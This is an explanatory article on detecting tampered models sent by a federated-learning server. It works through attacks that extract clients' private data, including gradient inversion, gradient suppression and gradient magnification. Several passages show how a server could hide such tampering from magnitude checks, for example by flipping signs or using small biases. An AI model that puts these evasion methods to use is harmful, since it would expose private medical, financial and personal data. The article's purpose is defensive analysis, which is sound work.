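# Detecting a Tampered Model from a Federated-Learning Server: Parameter Magnitudes and Comparison Across Rounds

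## How a server can use the shared model to extract private data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate owners, without collecting the data in one place. A central server sends the current model to the owners' devices, known as clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates to improve the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. A phone holds everything its owner types, including passwords, and the owner may not want a copy on a company's servers. Google later trained parts of its Gboard keyboard this way, and Apple built a system that trained speech recognition for Siri. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues,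 2026) also lists federations of hospitals that train on medical records and of banks that train fraud detectors.

The raw data stays where it is, but every update is computed from that data and can reveal a good deal about it. How much it reveals depends partly on the model, which the server supplies. A malicious server can therefore set the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) so that the updates reveal individual photographs or sentences. A client that recognised the tampering could refuse to train on the model, and the server would get nothing. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the outset that clients must still place some trust in the server.

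### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round of training into five steps. The server first selects some of the available clients; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The server then sends the selected clients the current parameters and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data. The server collects and averages the results, perhaps dropping slow clients once enough others have responded. Finally, it uses the average to update the shared model, which is the starting point for the next round.

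What a client returns depends on the algorithm. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent) it returns a gradient. This is a list with one number per parameter, and each number gives the rate at which the loss, a measure of the model's error, would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The server averages the gradients, giving more weight to clients with more data, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

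new parameters = old parameters − η × (weighted average of the clients' gradients)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

In FedAvg (federated averaging), each client takes many such steps on its own copy of the model, then returns the resulting parameters for the server to average. A client that works through 600 examples 20 times in batches of 50 takes 240 steps before it replies. If the client instead makes one pass with all its data in a single batch, FedAvg reduces to FedSGD. With the extra local steps, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than with one synchronised step per round.

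Federations also differ greatly in size. Avent and colleagues call a federation of organisations "cross-silo" and one of phones or similar devices "cross-device". A cross-silo federation typically has between 2 and 100 clients, which are almost always available. They can take part in every round and keep records between rounds, so a hospital can easily save last week's model for comparison. A cross-device federation may draw on as many as ten billion devices, from which the server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, and a given phone will probably take part only once, so it may have no earlier model to compare. Phones that do return may do so after a long gap. Google's older keyboard system let each phone contribute only once in a set period, for example 144 hours.

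### Why a gradient can contain the data

For some models, the server can extract private data just by reading the gradient. McMahan and colleagues gave the example of a model whose input has one entry for each word in the vocabulary. Only the words that a user typed produce non-zero gradients, so the server can see which words those were. Recovering a photograph usually takes more work, but for one common type of layer the server can do it by division alone.

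In a fully connected layer every neuron receives every input. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias:

y = w·x + b

Write L for the loss. Raising the bias by a small amount raises y by the same amount, so ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂y. Raising a weight by a small amount raises y by that amount times the matching input, so ∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂y) × x. The two gradients share the factor ∂L/∂y, and dividing one by the other removes it:

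x = (∂L/∂w) ÷ (∂L/∂b)

The only condition is that the bias gradient is non-zero. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, proved a more general version. If a network has a fully connected layer with a bias, preceded only by fully connected layers, and each of these layers receives some non-zero gradient, then the gradients determine a single input exactly. This holds regardless of the rest of the network's architecture.

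For example, if a neuron has weights 1 and 0.5 and bias 0.1, and the private input is (0.2, 0.8), the output is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7. If the correct answer is 0.2 and the loss is half the squared error, then ∂L/∂y is the error, 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The client returns a bias gradient of 0.5 and weight gradients of 0.1 and 0.4. The server divides each weight gradient by the bias gradient and recovers the private input, (0.2, 0.8).

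Suppose the client now trains on two examples at once and returns the average gradient, as clients normally do. The second input is (0.6, 0.4) and its correct answer is 0.6. The neuron outputs 0.9, so the error is 0.3. The average bias gradient is 0.4 and the average weight gradients are 0.14 and 0.26. The same division now gives (0.35, 0.65), a mixture of the two inputs weighted in proportion to their errors, with five eighths from the first and three eighths from the second. Many other pairs of examples would give the same mixture, and a batch of a hundred examples would obscure the individual inputs far more.

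A malicious server tries to separate the examples that the client averaged together. Many networks pass each neuron's output through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. An example that drives the neuron below zero contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. In the case above, suppose the server lowers the bias from 0.1 to −0.7 before sending out the model. The first example now gives −0.1, which ReLU replaces with zero, and the second gives 0.1, so only the second still contributes. Its error is now −0.5, so the averaged bias gradient is −0.25 and the weight gradients are −0.15 and −0.10. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (0.6, 0.4), which is exactly the second input, even though the client averaged over both examples.

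The value −0.7 works because it falls between the two examples. A real server has not seen the examples, so it has to estimate such values from similar data or rely on chance across many neurons. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) tested batches of 100 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, on a first layer of 1,000 neurons. Even with ordinary random weights, 4.4% of the active neurons responded to exactly one image, and the server could recover 21.8% of the images without error. After the researchers altered the weights so that each neuron would respond only rarely, the share of active neurons responding to exactly one image rose to 51.4%, and the share of images recovered roughly doubled, to 45.7%.

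FedAvg does not remove the leak either. The server has the parameters it sent, so it can subtract them from the ones the client returns to get the sum of the local steps. If the same single example produced a neuron's gradient at every step, the neuron's weight gradient at each step is that example times its bias gradient. Dividing the summed weight gradients by the summed bias gradients therefore still recovers the example.

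The formula recovers the input to the fully connected layer. In most image classifiers that layer sits near the end, after many convolutional layers (which scan the image for local patterns), so the division yields an intermediate summary of the picture. An attacker must then reconstruct the picture from that summary, or search for an image whose gradient resembles the one the client sent. Geiping and colleagues used the search method and could still recognise several images from a gradient averaged over 100 images. The search is slow and its results are often imperfect, so a server has a reason to alter the model to make recovery easier.

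### Secure aggregation

Averaging over many clients blurs the data further, provided that the server never sees the individual updates. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only their sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which each pair of clients agrees on a random mask that one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose that one client holds the number 5, another holds 7, their mask is 40, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The first sends 5 + 40 = 45, the second sends 7 − 40, which wraps to 67, and the server adds these to get 112, which wraps to 12. Neither message alone reveals anything about the number behind it. Phones often drop out halfway, leaving masks that do not cancel, so clients also hold encrypted shares of one another's secrets, which the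 server can use to rebuild the missing masks. A second mask on each update keeps it hidden if the server falsely claims that the client dropped out.

With FedSGD, a sum over 100 clients with 50 examples each mixes 5,000 examples, and even if the server extracts one, it cannot tell whose it was. But secure aggregation protects only the updates that clients submit. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) pointed out that clients compute those updates from parameters the server chose, and showed that a server can defeat the protection by sending different parameters to different clients.

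*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google trained Gboard language models with secure aggregation, on a system that scales to thousands of clients per round. According to Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, published in May 2026, the need for devices to stay online through several exchanges has limited its spread. In Google's newest production system for Gboard, described in a 2026 paper by Daly and colleagues, phones upload encrypted training data that only publicly logged programs running inside protected server hardware can decrypt. The training takes place on the server, so a phone in that system has no incoming model to inspect. Tampered models are a problem for federations whose clients still train locally.

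### Servers that observe and servers that alter the model

Researchers distinguish two kinds of untrustworthy server. A passive server, also known as "honest-but-curious", follows the protocol but stores and analyses everything it receives. An intruder who can copy data from the server but cannot deploy new code on it is one example. The attack by Geiping and colleagues also assumes a passive server, which cannot change the architecture or send parameters that do not represent the real shared model. Inspecting the model will not expose a passive server, because the model is genuine. Clients therefore need other protection, such as secure aggregation or adding noise to their updates.

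A malicious server departs from the protocol, here by altering the model. Early attacks added layers, which clients can easily spot because they know the agreed architecture. Later attacks change only the parameter values, which is harder for clients to detect.

Published work makes convenient assumptions about whether clients would notice a server's manipulations. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) excludes malicious servers, partly because earlier studies found their manipulations detectable. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) also considers only passive servers, and notes more cautiously that clients who audit the model may expose an active one. *No More Guessing* (2026), which presents a new attack by a malicious server, assumes that clients apply the parameters they receive without checking them.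 An attack that depends on this last assumption may fail against a client that does check, but the possibility of detection protects clients only if they run the check.

A larger literature covers the reverse problem, in which an honest server inspects updates from clients that may be poisoning the model. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) is a recent example.

### What a client has to judge by

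A client that does look has four sources of evidence:

- The parameters it received. It can measure how large they are and how they are arranged, without using any data.
- Its own data. It can run the received model on its examples and see how large the errors are.
- The gradient it computes. Training on a tampered model may produce gradients that are unusually small, or that a few examples dominate.
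- Whatever it saved earlier. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, assume that each client keeps the model it trained in the last round it joined, at the cost of storing one extra set of parameters.

In the standard protocol, the client does not have the honest model for the current round, which would directly reveal any tampering, and it cannot see what the server sent to other clients. It must instead judge the received model against a substitute, such as a rule about normal parameter values or an older model. The client must finish this check before sending its update, because it cannot take back data it has already sent.

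Two rates measure how well a check works, and Carletti and colleagues count both by round, from the client's point of view. The true positive rate is the share of attack rounds that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest rounds that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a check that flagged every round would have a perfect true positive rate.

Attack rounds may also be rare, because a server can tamper with the model once and behave honestly in every other round. Suppose a hospital takes part in 200 rounds, one of them with a tampered model, and its check catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of honest rounds. The hospital should expect one correct alarm and about two false ones. If the check wrongly flagged 30% of honest rounds, the hospital should expect about 60 false alarms, and it would lose those rounds if it refused to train after each alarm.

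## What magnitude inspection measures and what it ignores

The simplest check a client can run on a received model uses only the sizes of the parameters. It needs no training data and no earlier model. The client calculates a few statistics for each layer and compares each one with a baseline, the value it would expect from an honest server. If a statistic is too far from its baseline, the client refuses to train.

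### The statistics

For a layer with weights w₁ to wₙ, five numbers cover most of what a client can learn from size alone:

- The norm, √(w₁² + … + wₙ²), which measures the layer's overall size.
- The largest absolute value.
- The mean absolute value.
- The spread, here the standard deviation of the absolute values.
- The share of weights that are exactly zero.

Different kinds of tampering change different magnitude statistics. Suppose a layer has one million weights that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, so its norm is about 20 and its largest weight is about 0.1. If the server replaces one weight with 2, the largest absolute value rises about twentyfold, but the norm rises only to 20.1 and the mean absolute value by about 0.01%. If the server sets 99 of every 100 weights to zero, the norm falls to about 2 and the share of zeros jumps to 99%, but the largest absolute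 value drops only slightly, to about 0.08.

A client should therefore track several statistics for each layer, because a total for the whole model can hide one abnormal layer. It should also track biases separately from weights. In the earlier example, the server isolated one input by lowering a single bias from 0.1 to −0.7. That change would stand out among biases of about 0.1 but go unnoticed among thousands of weights.

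### Rearranged weights

All five statistics depend only on the collection of absolute values in a layer, so a server can rearrange the layer's weights or flip their signs without changing any of the five. Doing so usually changes what the layer computes, and can change it in the way an attacker needs.

One example is a layer of two neurons with two inputs each and no biases. In an "independent" version, the neurons have weights (0.3, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.3). In a "mirrored" one, they have weights (0.3, −0.4) and (−0.3, 0.4).

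| | Independent pair | Mirrored pair |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of each neuron's weights | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Norm of the layer | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Spread of absolute values | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share of zeros | 0 | 0 |
| Rank | 2 | 1 |

Only the last row differs. The rank is the size of the largest group of neurons in which no neuron's weights can be built by scaling and adding the weights of the others. In the mirrored pair, one neuron's weights are −1 times the other's, so whenever one neuron's output before ReLU is positive, the other's is negative, and the two never fire together.

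This matters for the two private inputs from the previous section, (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4). Both pairs contain the neuron (0.3, −0.4), which gives −0.26 for the first input and 0.02 for the second, so it fires only for (0.6, 0.4). In the independent pair, the other neuron gives 0.32 and 0.36, so it fires for both inputs and its gradient mixes them. In the mirrored pair, the other neuron gives 0.26 and −0.02, so it fires only for (0.2, 0.8). As long as both neurons receive some gradient, a server that sent the mirrored pair can recover both inputs by dividing weight gradients by bias gradients. With the independent pair, the same division recovers only (0.6, 0.4).

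In an attack that Carletti and colleagues analyse, the server sets the weights and bias of every second neuron in a layer to a negative multiple of its neighbour's. The multiple does not have to be −1, but if it is, the paired neurons' parameters have identical magnitudes. To detect the pairs, a client needs to check the layer's structure, for example its rank.

Keeping the signs helps a little. The signed mean of the four weights is 0.15 in the independent pair and 0 in the mirrored pair. But a mean of zero is hardly suspicious, since positive and negative weights largely cancel in most wide layers, and reordering the weights does not change the signed mean. Even in this tiny layer, the server can choose among 96 different layers that share the same five statistics, because two weights of size 0.3 and two of size 0.4 can fill four positions in 6 ways, each with 16 choices of sign.

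A check can reasonably overlook some rearrangements of parameters because they are harmless. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) point out in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* that reordering a convolutional network's filters consistently across all layers leaves its accuracy unchanged.

Conversely, the size of a weight vector can change while the network's function stays the same. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale a neuron's output to a standard range. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) explain in *Rotational Equilibrium* that a properly placed normalisation layer makes the network's output independent of the length of the weight vector before it. A server could therefore shrink an oversized weight vector to an ordinary norm without changing what the network computes. The gradient for those weights would grow in inverse proportion, so halving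 the weights would double the gradient.

### Starting values and public models as baselines

A client still has to decide what size is normal. It knows the architecture, and most architectures come with a standard rule for drawing the random starting weights, so it can work out the normal range for an untrained model. That range is useful only early on, because honest training soon moves weights outside it.

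In *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, Ding (2026) fitted a curve, described by its shape and scale, to the absolute weights in each matrix of 12 public language models from seven families. One family, Pythia, has public checkpoints from the first step of training to the last. Between those two steps, the typical scale of one kind of attention matrix grew by 43% in the smallest Pythia model and by 678% in a medium-sized one. In the smallest model, the scale peaked early and then fell by 46%. A client using these magnitudes as a baseline would need to know how far training had progressed, and in a federation it would normally have to trust the server for that information.

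The training settings matter too. Many optimisers apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, while the gradient steps tend to make the weights larger. Kosson and colleagues showed that the two effects eventually balance. For AdamW, a widely used optimiser, they predict that a neuron followed by normalisation will settle at a norm of about

√(η × C ÷ 2λ)

where η is the learning rate, C is the number of weights entering the neuron and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With 1,000 weights, a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, the norm settles near 2.2. With a decay of 0.01 it settles near 7.1. Both models are honest, and a client that did not know the setting could not tell which norm to expect. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) adds that weights in real training often do stabilise near the predicted value, but that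 the time they take varies a good deal. The formula also describes one optimiser running without interruption, whereas FedAvg repeatedly averages models that clients have trained separately.

A client could instead measure public models of the same architecture. This would at least give it trained weights for comparison, but untampered models differ widely. In Ding's collection, the scale of the weights varied nearly tenfold between families, and the largest weights varied even more. All eight models for which Ding could examine individual blocks (the repeated units of a transformer) contained isolated weights far larger than the rest. For each block, Ding divided the largest weight by the 99th percentile, the size that only 1% of weights exceed. This ratio was 6.6 in the median block of one Pythia model and 107 in the most extreme block of OLMo-1-7B. A client that set its limit at 107 to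 avoid false alarms would let a server enlarge the largest weight in that median Pythia block about sixteenfold.

These outliers develop during ordinary training. The smallest Pythia model had none at the first step, but one weight had reached about 1.0 by step 5,000 and 1.2 by the end, more than 14 times the 99th percentile. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on compressing models, found in every model it examined a few columns with a single weight about a hundred times too large for the number format it was using. A very large maximum is therefore weak evidence of tampering in a language model. Its position may be more useful evidence. In LLaMA2-7B, according to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), the extreme weights are concentrated in one type of matrix in the second layer and the last two layers. An outlier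 elsewhere would be more suspicious, but only to a client that already knew where outliers normally occur in that model.

Normal parameter values vary even among models with the same architecture. Unterthiner and colleagues trained a small convolutional network of 4,970 weights about 120,000 times on four image datasets, varying the optimiser, learning rate, starting weights and other settings. Given only the mean, variance and percentiles of each layer's weights and biases, their predictor explained more than 98% of the variation in the networks' accuracy. The norms alone explained at least 96%. Good and bad networks must therefore differ systematically in the sizes of their parameters, so a baseline taken from well-trained public models may not suit a federation in its early rounds. In one group of networks, the largest bias in the final layer was below 0.1 in every network that performed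 barely better than chance and above 0.1 in all the others.

For the feed-forward matrices, which make up a large part of a transformer, the shape of Ding's fitted curve was much more stable than its scale, with a median between 1.186 and 1.204 in all 12 models. A client could use that band as a baseline, but it would catch only some kinds of tampering. Ding discards the smallest and largest tenth of the weights before fitting the curve so that outliers will not affect it, and a server could hide oversized weights among the largest weights it discards. Some attention matrices fall far outside the band even in honest models, with one as low as 0.25. The fit also uses only absolute values, so it cannot distinguish the mirrored pair from the independent one.

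### A baseline from the client's own training steps

In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li (2025) proposed a detector that needs no outside reference. When a client receives a model, it first runs a short "warm-up" on a small random sample of its own data (in their experiments, five steps of gradient descent on 128 examples). The client records the state of the model after each step and looks for sudden changes in its statistics. Nothing leaves the device during the warm-up, so the client can still withdraw from the round.

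The detector does not examine the whole model. It monitors the layers that known attacks tend to alter:

- the first and last fully connected layers
- the first convolutional layer, if there is one
- up to three batch normalisation layers, which rescale values using averages over the whole batch
- the first and last attention layers, if the model is a transformer.

It tracks the outputs of the batch normalisation layers and the weights and biases of most other layers. For each, it records the mean, the standard deviation and the largest absolute value. The mean and standard deviation appear to be those of the signed values, so they are slightly more informative than the same statistics of absolute values, but reordering the values would not change them.

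The client then converts each new measurement x into a Z-score:

Z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

Here μ is the mean of the earlier measurements in the warm-up and σ is their standard deviation. A Z-score of 3 means the new value lies three standard deviations from the mean. If any score in any monitored layer exceeds a threshold, the client treats the model as malicious.

Wang and Li ran the whole warm-up in 0.72 to 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer with an RTX 4090, a powerful graphics card, so a phone would probably need longer. A hospital could easily tolerate the delay.

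They monitored an honestly trained ResNet18, a common image classifier, over about 37 rounds. The highest Z-score rose gradually until round 18 and then fluctuated, with peaks below 4,000. They compared this with a ResNet18 tampered with by gradient magnification, an attack introduced in *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022). The attack sets most of the final layer's weights to zero and can give it very large biases. After one warm-up step, the Z-score for the mean of that layer's biases was 9.75 × 10¹⁰, more than 20 million times the honest peak.

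Wang and Li report a Z-score of about 487,000 for the mean of the final layer's weights, but only 2,160 for their standard deviation and 814 for their largest absolute value. The last two are below the honest peak of 4,000, so a client that checked only the largest absolute value would have missed the attack, presumably because setting weights to zero does not increase any weight's absolute value. The scores were below 50 for the convolutional layer and about 20 or less for the batch normalisation layers.

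Any threshold between 4,000 and 9.75 × 10¹⁰ would separate these two models. Wang and Li do not give the value they used, and one attack is little evidence of where the threshold should be for others. A more subtle attack might score in the hundreds, and lowering the threshold that far would also flag honest rounds.

### How much the tests cover

Wang and Li present the detector as a defence against "the full spectrum of known gradient leakage attacks", but they report Z-scores only for gradient magnification, on one architecture and one set of images. Their appendix describes how several other attacks alter a model, including attacks on the first fully connected layer, convolutional filters and transformers, but reports no tests of the detector against them. They ran one other attack, which inserts an extra layer, but used it to evaluate a different, gradient-based measure. They included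 the batch normalisation outputs to catch SEER, an attack in which the server trains the tampered model instead of setting its parameters by hand, but they give no scores for it.

They also don't report a true or false positive rate. Their example of an honest model was trained centrally, not in a federation. In a federation, a client's data may be very different from everyone else's, so the client's first few training steps may pull even an honest model sharply in a new direction. That could push honest scores above 4,000, and nobody can set a sensible threshold without measuring this effect.

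Carletti and colleagues object that the detector relies on a fixed list of vulnerable layers. A server that knows the list can look for an attack that works through other layers. The client could monitor every layer instead, but that would take more time, and the extra measurements would create more chances of a false alarm.

### What the Z-scores compare

The detector reports Z-scores in the thousands from a short record, so it must leave the newest measurement out of the mean and standard deviation used to judge it. Shiffler proved that if a value is included in both, its Z-score cannot exceed (n − 1) ÷ √n, where n is the number of values. For five values, the limit is about 1.8.

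Even then, such a high score need not mean a large change. Suppose the largest bias in a layer measures 0.500, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.500 after the first four steps. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.0007. If the fifth measurement is 0.510, the Z-score is about 14, although the bias has grown by only 2%. The score would be even higher if the earlier values had varied less. The figure of 9.75 × 10¹⁰ is particularly hard to interpret because it comes from a single warm-up step. At that point there is at most one earlier measurement, so there is no spread to divide by, and Wang and Li do not explain what they used instead. The figure shows that the model was far outside the honest range, but not how far the biases had moved.

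Wang and Li's "historical baseline" covers only the few steps of one warm-up. This lets a phone use the detector the first time it takes part, but the detector doesn't use anything the client has saved from earlier rounds. If the server sends a hospital a model quite unlike last week's, the detector will flag it only if the new model also behaves oddly during the warm-up.

The baseline also comes from the model under suspicion, so if the server has already made a parameter abnormal, the client treats that value as normal. Suppose the server sends a layer with a bias of 1,000, and its values after the first four training steps are 1,000.000, 1,000.001, 999.999 and 1,000.000. If the fifth value is 1,000.001, its Z-score is about 1.4, which is ordinary. The detector responds to parameters that change abruptly during training, and this one hardly changes. A client that also compared the bias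 with almost any outside baseline, even a crude one, would reject the model before the first training step.

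## Attacks that leave parameters of abnormal size

Magnitude inspection is most useful against a server that needs to switch off large parts of a network. The server usually has to do this by setting many parameters to zero or making a few very large, and a client can easily measure both changes. Two attacks work this way. Gradient suppression silences every client but one, so that a sum over many clients contains only one client's update, while gradient magnification silences every example but one within a batch. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) calls both attacks "example disaggregation" because they undo the mixing that should protect the data.

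### Gradient suppression

Secure aggregation hides each update inside a sum, but it cannot hide an update if every other term is zero. Pasquini and colleagues exploit this through what they call "model inconsistency", where the server sends different parameters to different clients in the same round. The server sends the honest model to a target client and sends every other client a tampered model that produces a zero gradient on any data. The clients then run secure aggregation correctly, but the sum equals the target's gradient, no matter how many clients take part.

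The attack also works with FedAvg, where the silenced clients return the parameters they received unchanged. Suppose three of them received a bias of −0.35, while the target received 0.10 and its training changed this to 0.08. The four returned values add up to −0.97. The server subtracts the three values of −0.35 that it sent, gets 0.08, and calculates that the target's training changed the bias by −0.02. It still has to reconstruct the target's examples from this update, as a passive server would without secure aggregation.

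To produce a zero gradient, the server exploits ReLU, which makes a neuron's output zero whenever y = w·x + b is negative. The gradient for each of the neuron's weights is

∂L/∂wᵢ = (∂L/∂output) × (slope of ReLU at y) × xᵢ

The slope is 1 when y is positive and 0 when y is negative; software normally uses 0 at exactly zero too. A neuron whose y is never positive therefore gets no gradient for its weights or bias, regardless of the data and the loss. Honest training sometimes produces such "dead" neurons, so a client should not treat one as evidence of tampering, but it should be suspicious of a network in which every neuron is dead.

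In a plain ReLU network, the server only needs to make the first layer output only zeros, provided that no later bias is positive. Each neuron in the second layer then computes just its own bias, which the ReLU turns into zero, and the same happens in the layers that follow. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so its biases still receive a gradient. In ResNet50, these biases are 1,000 of about 25 million parameters, and Pasquini and colleagues found that the server could ignore them and still reconstruct images.

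### What the client can measure

Pasquini and colleagues describe several ways to kill a ReLU layer, and they look very different to a client that checks magnitudes.

| What the server does | When it works | Which statistics react |
|---|---|---|
| Sets all the weights to zero | No bias is positive | The norm falls to 0 and the share of zeros rises to 100% |
| Sets the scale and shift of a normalisation layer to zero | The normalisation comes just before the ReLU | The same two, but only in the normalisation layer |
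| Sets large negative biases | The server knows a limit on the inputs | The largest and mean absolute values of the biases rise |
| Makes every weight negative | No input is negative and no bias is positive | None, if the server only flips signs |

A normalisation layer standardises its input, multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. If both are zero, the output is zero. The client would notice a zero scale, because scales normally start at 1, but might not notice a zero shift, because shifts normally start at 0. It would also have to check these layers separately from the rest of the model, because they hold so few parameters. In ResNet18, the scales and shifts make up about 9,600 of 11.7 million parameters, so zeroing all of them would raise the share of zeros in the whole model by less than 0.1 percentage points.

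The bias needed to silence a neuron depends on the neuron's weights, and it may be too small to stand out. Take a neuron with weights (0.3, −0.2) whose inputs always lie between 0 and 1. Its weighted sum is at most 0.3, reached when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. A bias of −10 silences the neuron and is conspicuous. A bias of −0.35 also silences it, because the weighted sum plus the bias is then at most −0.05, but this bias looks ordinary next to weights of 0.3 and −0.2.

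Tampering would be easier to detect in a neuron with more inputs than in this small example. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs and its weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, its positive weights add up to about 8. The server would need a bias near −8 to be certain of silencing it. Real inputs rarely match the worst case, so −2 would probably be enough if the inputs varied independently, but even −2 would be conspicuous when the biases in an untampered model are around 0.1.

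The server can flip the signs of weights instead of using large biases. With weights of (−0.3, −0.2) and a bias of zero, the same neuron outputs zero for every input between 0 and 1, and all five magnitude statistics for its weights are unchanged. This method only requires non-negative inputs, which deeper layers often receive from an earlier ReLU. A client that also tracked the signed mean of the weights would detect the change. In a layer of a million weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, making every positive weight negative would move the signed mean from roughly zero to about −0.016, hundreds of times further than chance would explain.

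Suppression also works in networks without ReLU, but the server has to change more. It sets the weights of the last two layers to zero and chooses biases that make the second-to-last layer output zero. This is easy for most activation functions, but the sigmoid function only approaches zero as its input becomes very negative, so the server needs a bias of perhaps −20, which is again conspicuous. The last layer's weights then receive a tiny but nonzero gradient.

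A careful server can suppress clients' gradients without making any parameter unusually large or small, but the affected clients can still see that their gradients are zero or close to zero when they train.

### Gradient magnification

Gradient magnification, introduced by Wen and colleagues, changes only the final layer of a classifier. That layer gives each class a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Write pⱼ for the probability of class j, yⱼ for the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the others) and wⱼ for the weights that produce the class's score. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the signal that one image sends back to the earlier layers is

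Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ) × wⱼ

The server chooses a target class c and sets the weights of every other class to zero, leaving only the term (p_c − y_c) × w_c in the gradient that reaches the earlier layers. It then gives the other classes very large biases, so that the network assigns almost no probability to class c for any image. An image of another class (y_c = 0) then contributes almost nothing to this gradient, while an image of class c (y_c = 1) contributes almost exactly −w_c. If the server targets goldfish and a batch of 100 photographs contains one, the gradient comes almost entirely from that photograph.

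Wen and colleagues attacked a ResNet18 with 1,000 classes by setting 99.9% of the final layer's 512,000 weights to zero and all but one of its 1,000 biases to 1,000. These changes should be hard to miss when inspecting parameter magnitudes. If the classes had weights of similar size beforehand, the norm of the layer's weights falls to about a thirtieth and the mean absolute weight to a thousandth. Only the largest absolute weight might stay the same. This attack produced the enormous Z-scores in Wang and Li's test.

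The server could avoid some of these abnormal values. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and a difference of about 20 already makes p_c negligible, so the biases could be far smaller than 1,000. The server could also give every other class the same ordinary weights w instead of zeros. Because the terms (pⱼ − yⱼ) always add up to zero across the classes, the signal would become (p_c − y_c) × (w_c − w), which would still vanish for images of other classes. The weights would then have normal magnitudes, but 999 of their rows would be identical. The server would still need to set the bias of class c well below the others, and a client that tracked biases separately could notice that.

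Wen and colleagues have a second method for separating images of the target class when a batch contains several. The server keeps only one non-zero weight in the layer, which connects class c to one feature, a number that the earlier layers compute for each image. The score for class c is then β × (f − θ), where f is the feature, θ is a cut-off and β is a large multiplier.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, the multiplier is 1,000, and two goldfish photographs have feature values of 0.4 and 0.6. Their goldfish scores are −100 and 100, and every other class scores zero. The network gives the second photograph a probability of almost 1 of showing a goldfish, which is correct, so that image produces almost no gradient. It gives the first a probability of almost 0, so that image produces nearly all of the gradient. Images of other classes must have feature values below the cut-off, or they will contribute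 too. Wen and colleagues found that suitable features arise naturally in later rounds. This version is even more obvious to the client, because one weight is 1,000 and the other 511,999 are zero.

The server has to search for a good cut-off because it does not know the feature values in advance. When the clients are phones, it can estimate the feature's distribution from one group of clients and then attack others. In a test on 100 clients, each with 10 images of the target class, this isolated exactly one image 39% of the time, close to the theoretical 37% for a server that knows the distribution perfectly. When the clients are hospitals, the server can query the same client repeatedly and move the cut-off each time. Isolating one image out of 256 took eight rounds on average, so a hospital would have about eight chances to notice an abnormal model.

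Once the server has isolated an image, the batch offers very little protection. Wen and colleagues combined magnification with an existing attack on a vision transformer, after removing some of the transformer's components to suit that attack. Without magnification, image quality fell from 23.3 decibels (higher is better) for a single image to 8.4 for the best image in a batch of 256. With magnification, it fell only to 21.5.

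Garov and colleagues tested whether a server could make the attack look normal by reducing the multiplier. They judged this by a ratio called D-SNR, not by parameter sizes. A client can calculate D-SNR from the gradients of its own examples. For each layer, it divides the largest gradient norm of any single example by the sum of the norms of all the others, and then takes the highest ratio across the layers. If four examples have norms of 2, 1, 1 and 1 in a layer, the ratio for that layer is 0.67. If the last three norms shrink to 0.01 each, the ratio rises to about 67. For the original attack, D-SNR is infinite.

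On batches of 16 to 64 small images, the ratio was unusually high whenever the attack worked. Weakening the attack enough to bring the ratio into the honest range made it fail. The paper shows only three reconstructions from this experiment, so it doesn't establish exactly where the attack stops working. But the explanation is fairly convincing, since the attack succeeds because one example dominates the gradient, and the client can see this as well as the server can.

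A model that has not been tampered with can also produce a high ratio, for example if it has overfitted and only one example still has a sizeable error. Wen and colleagues regard this as a drawback of inspecting gradients, since clients would reject benign models. Garov and colleagues consider rejecting such a model desirable, because it does expose the example. A client that wants to protect its data should skip the round whether or not the model was tampered with, but it cannot conclude from a high ratio that the server is malicious.

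### Which clients receive the abnormal model

In gradient magnification, the server can send the same tampered model to every client, including the victim. The victim can therefore protect itself by checking the final layer for parameters of abnormal size before it trains.

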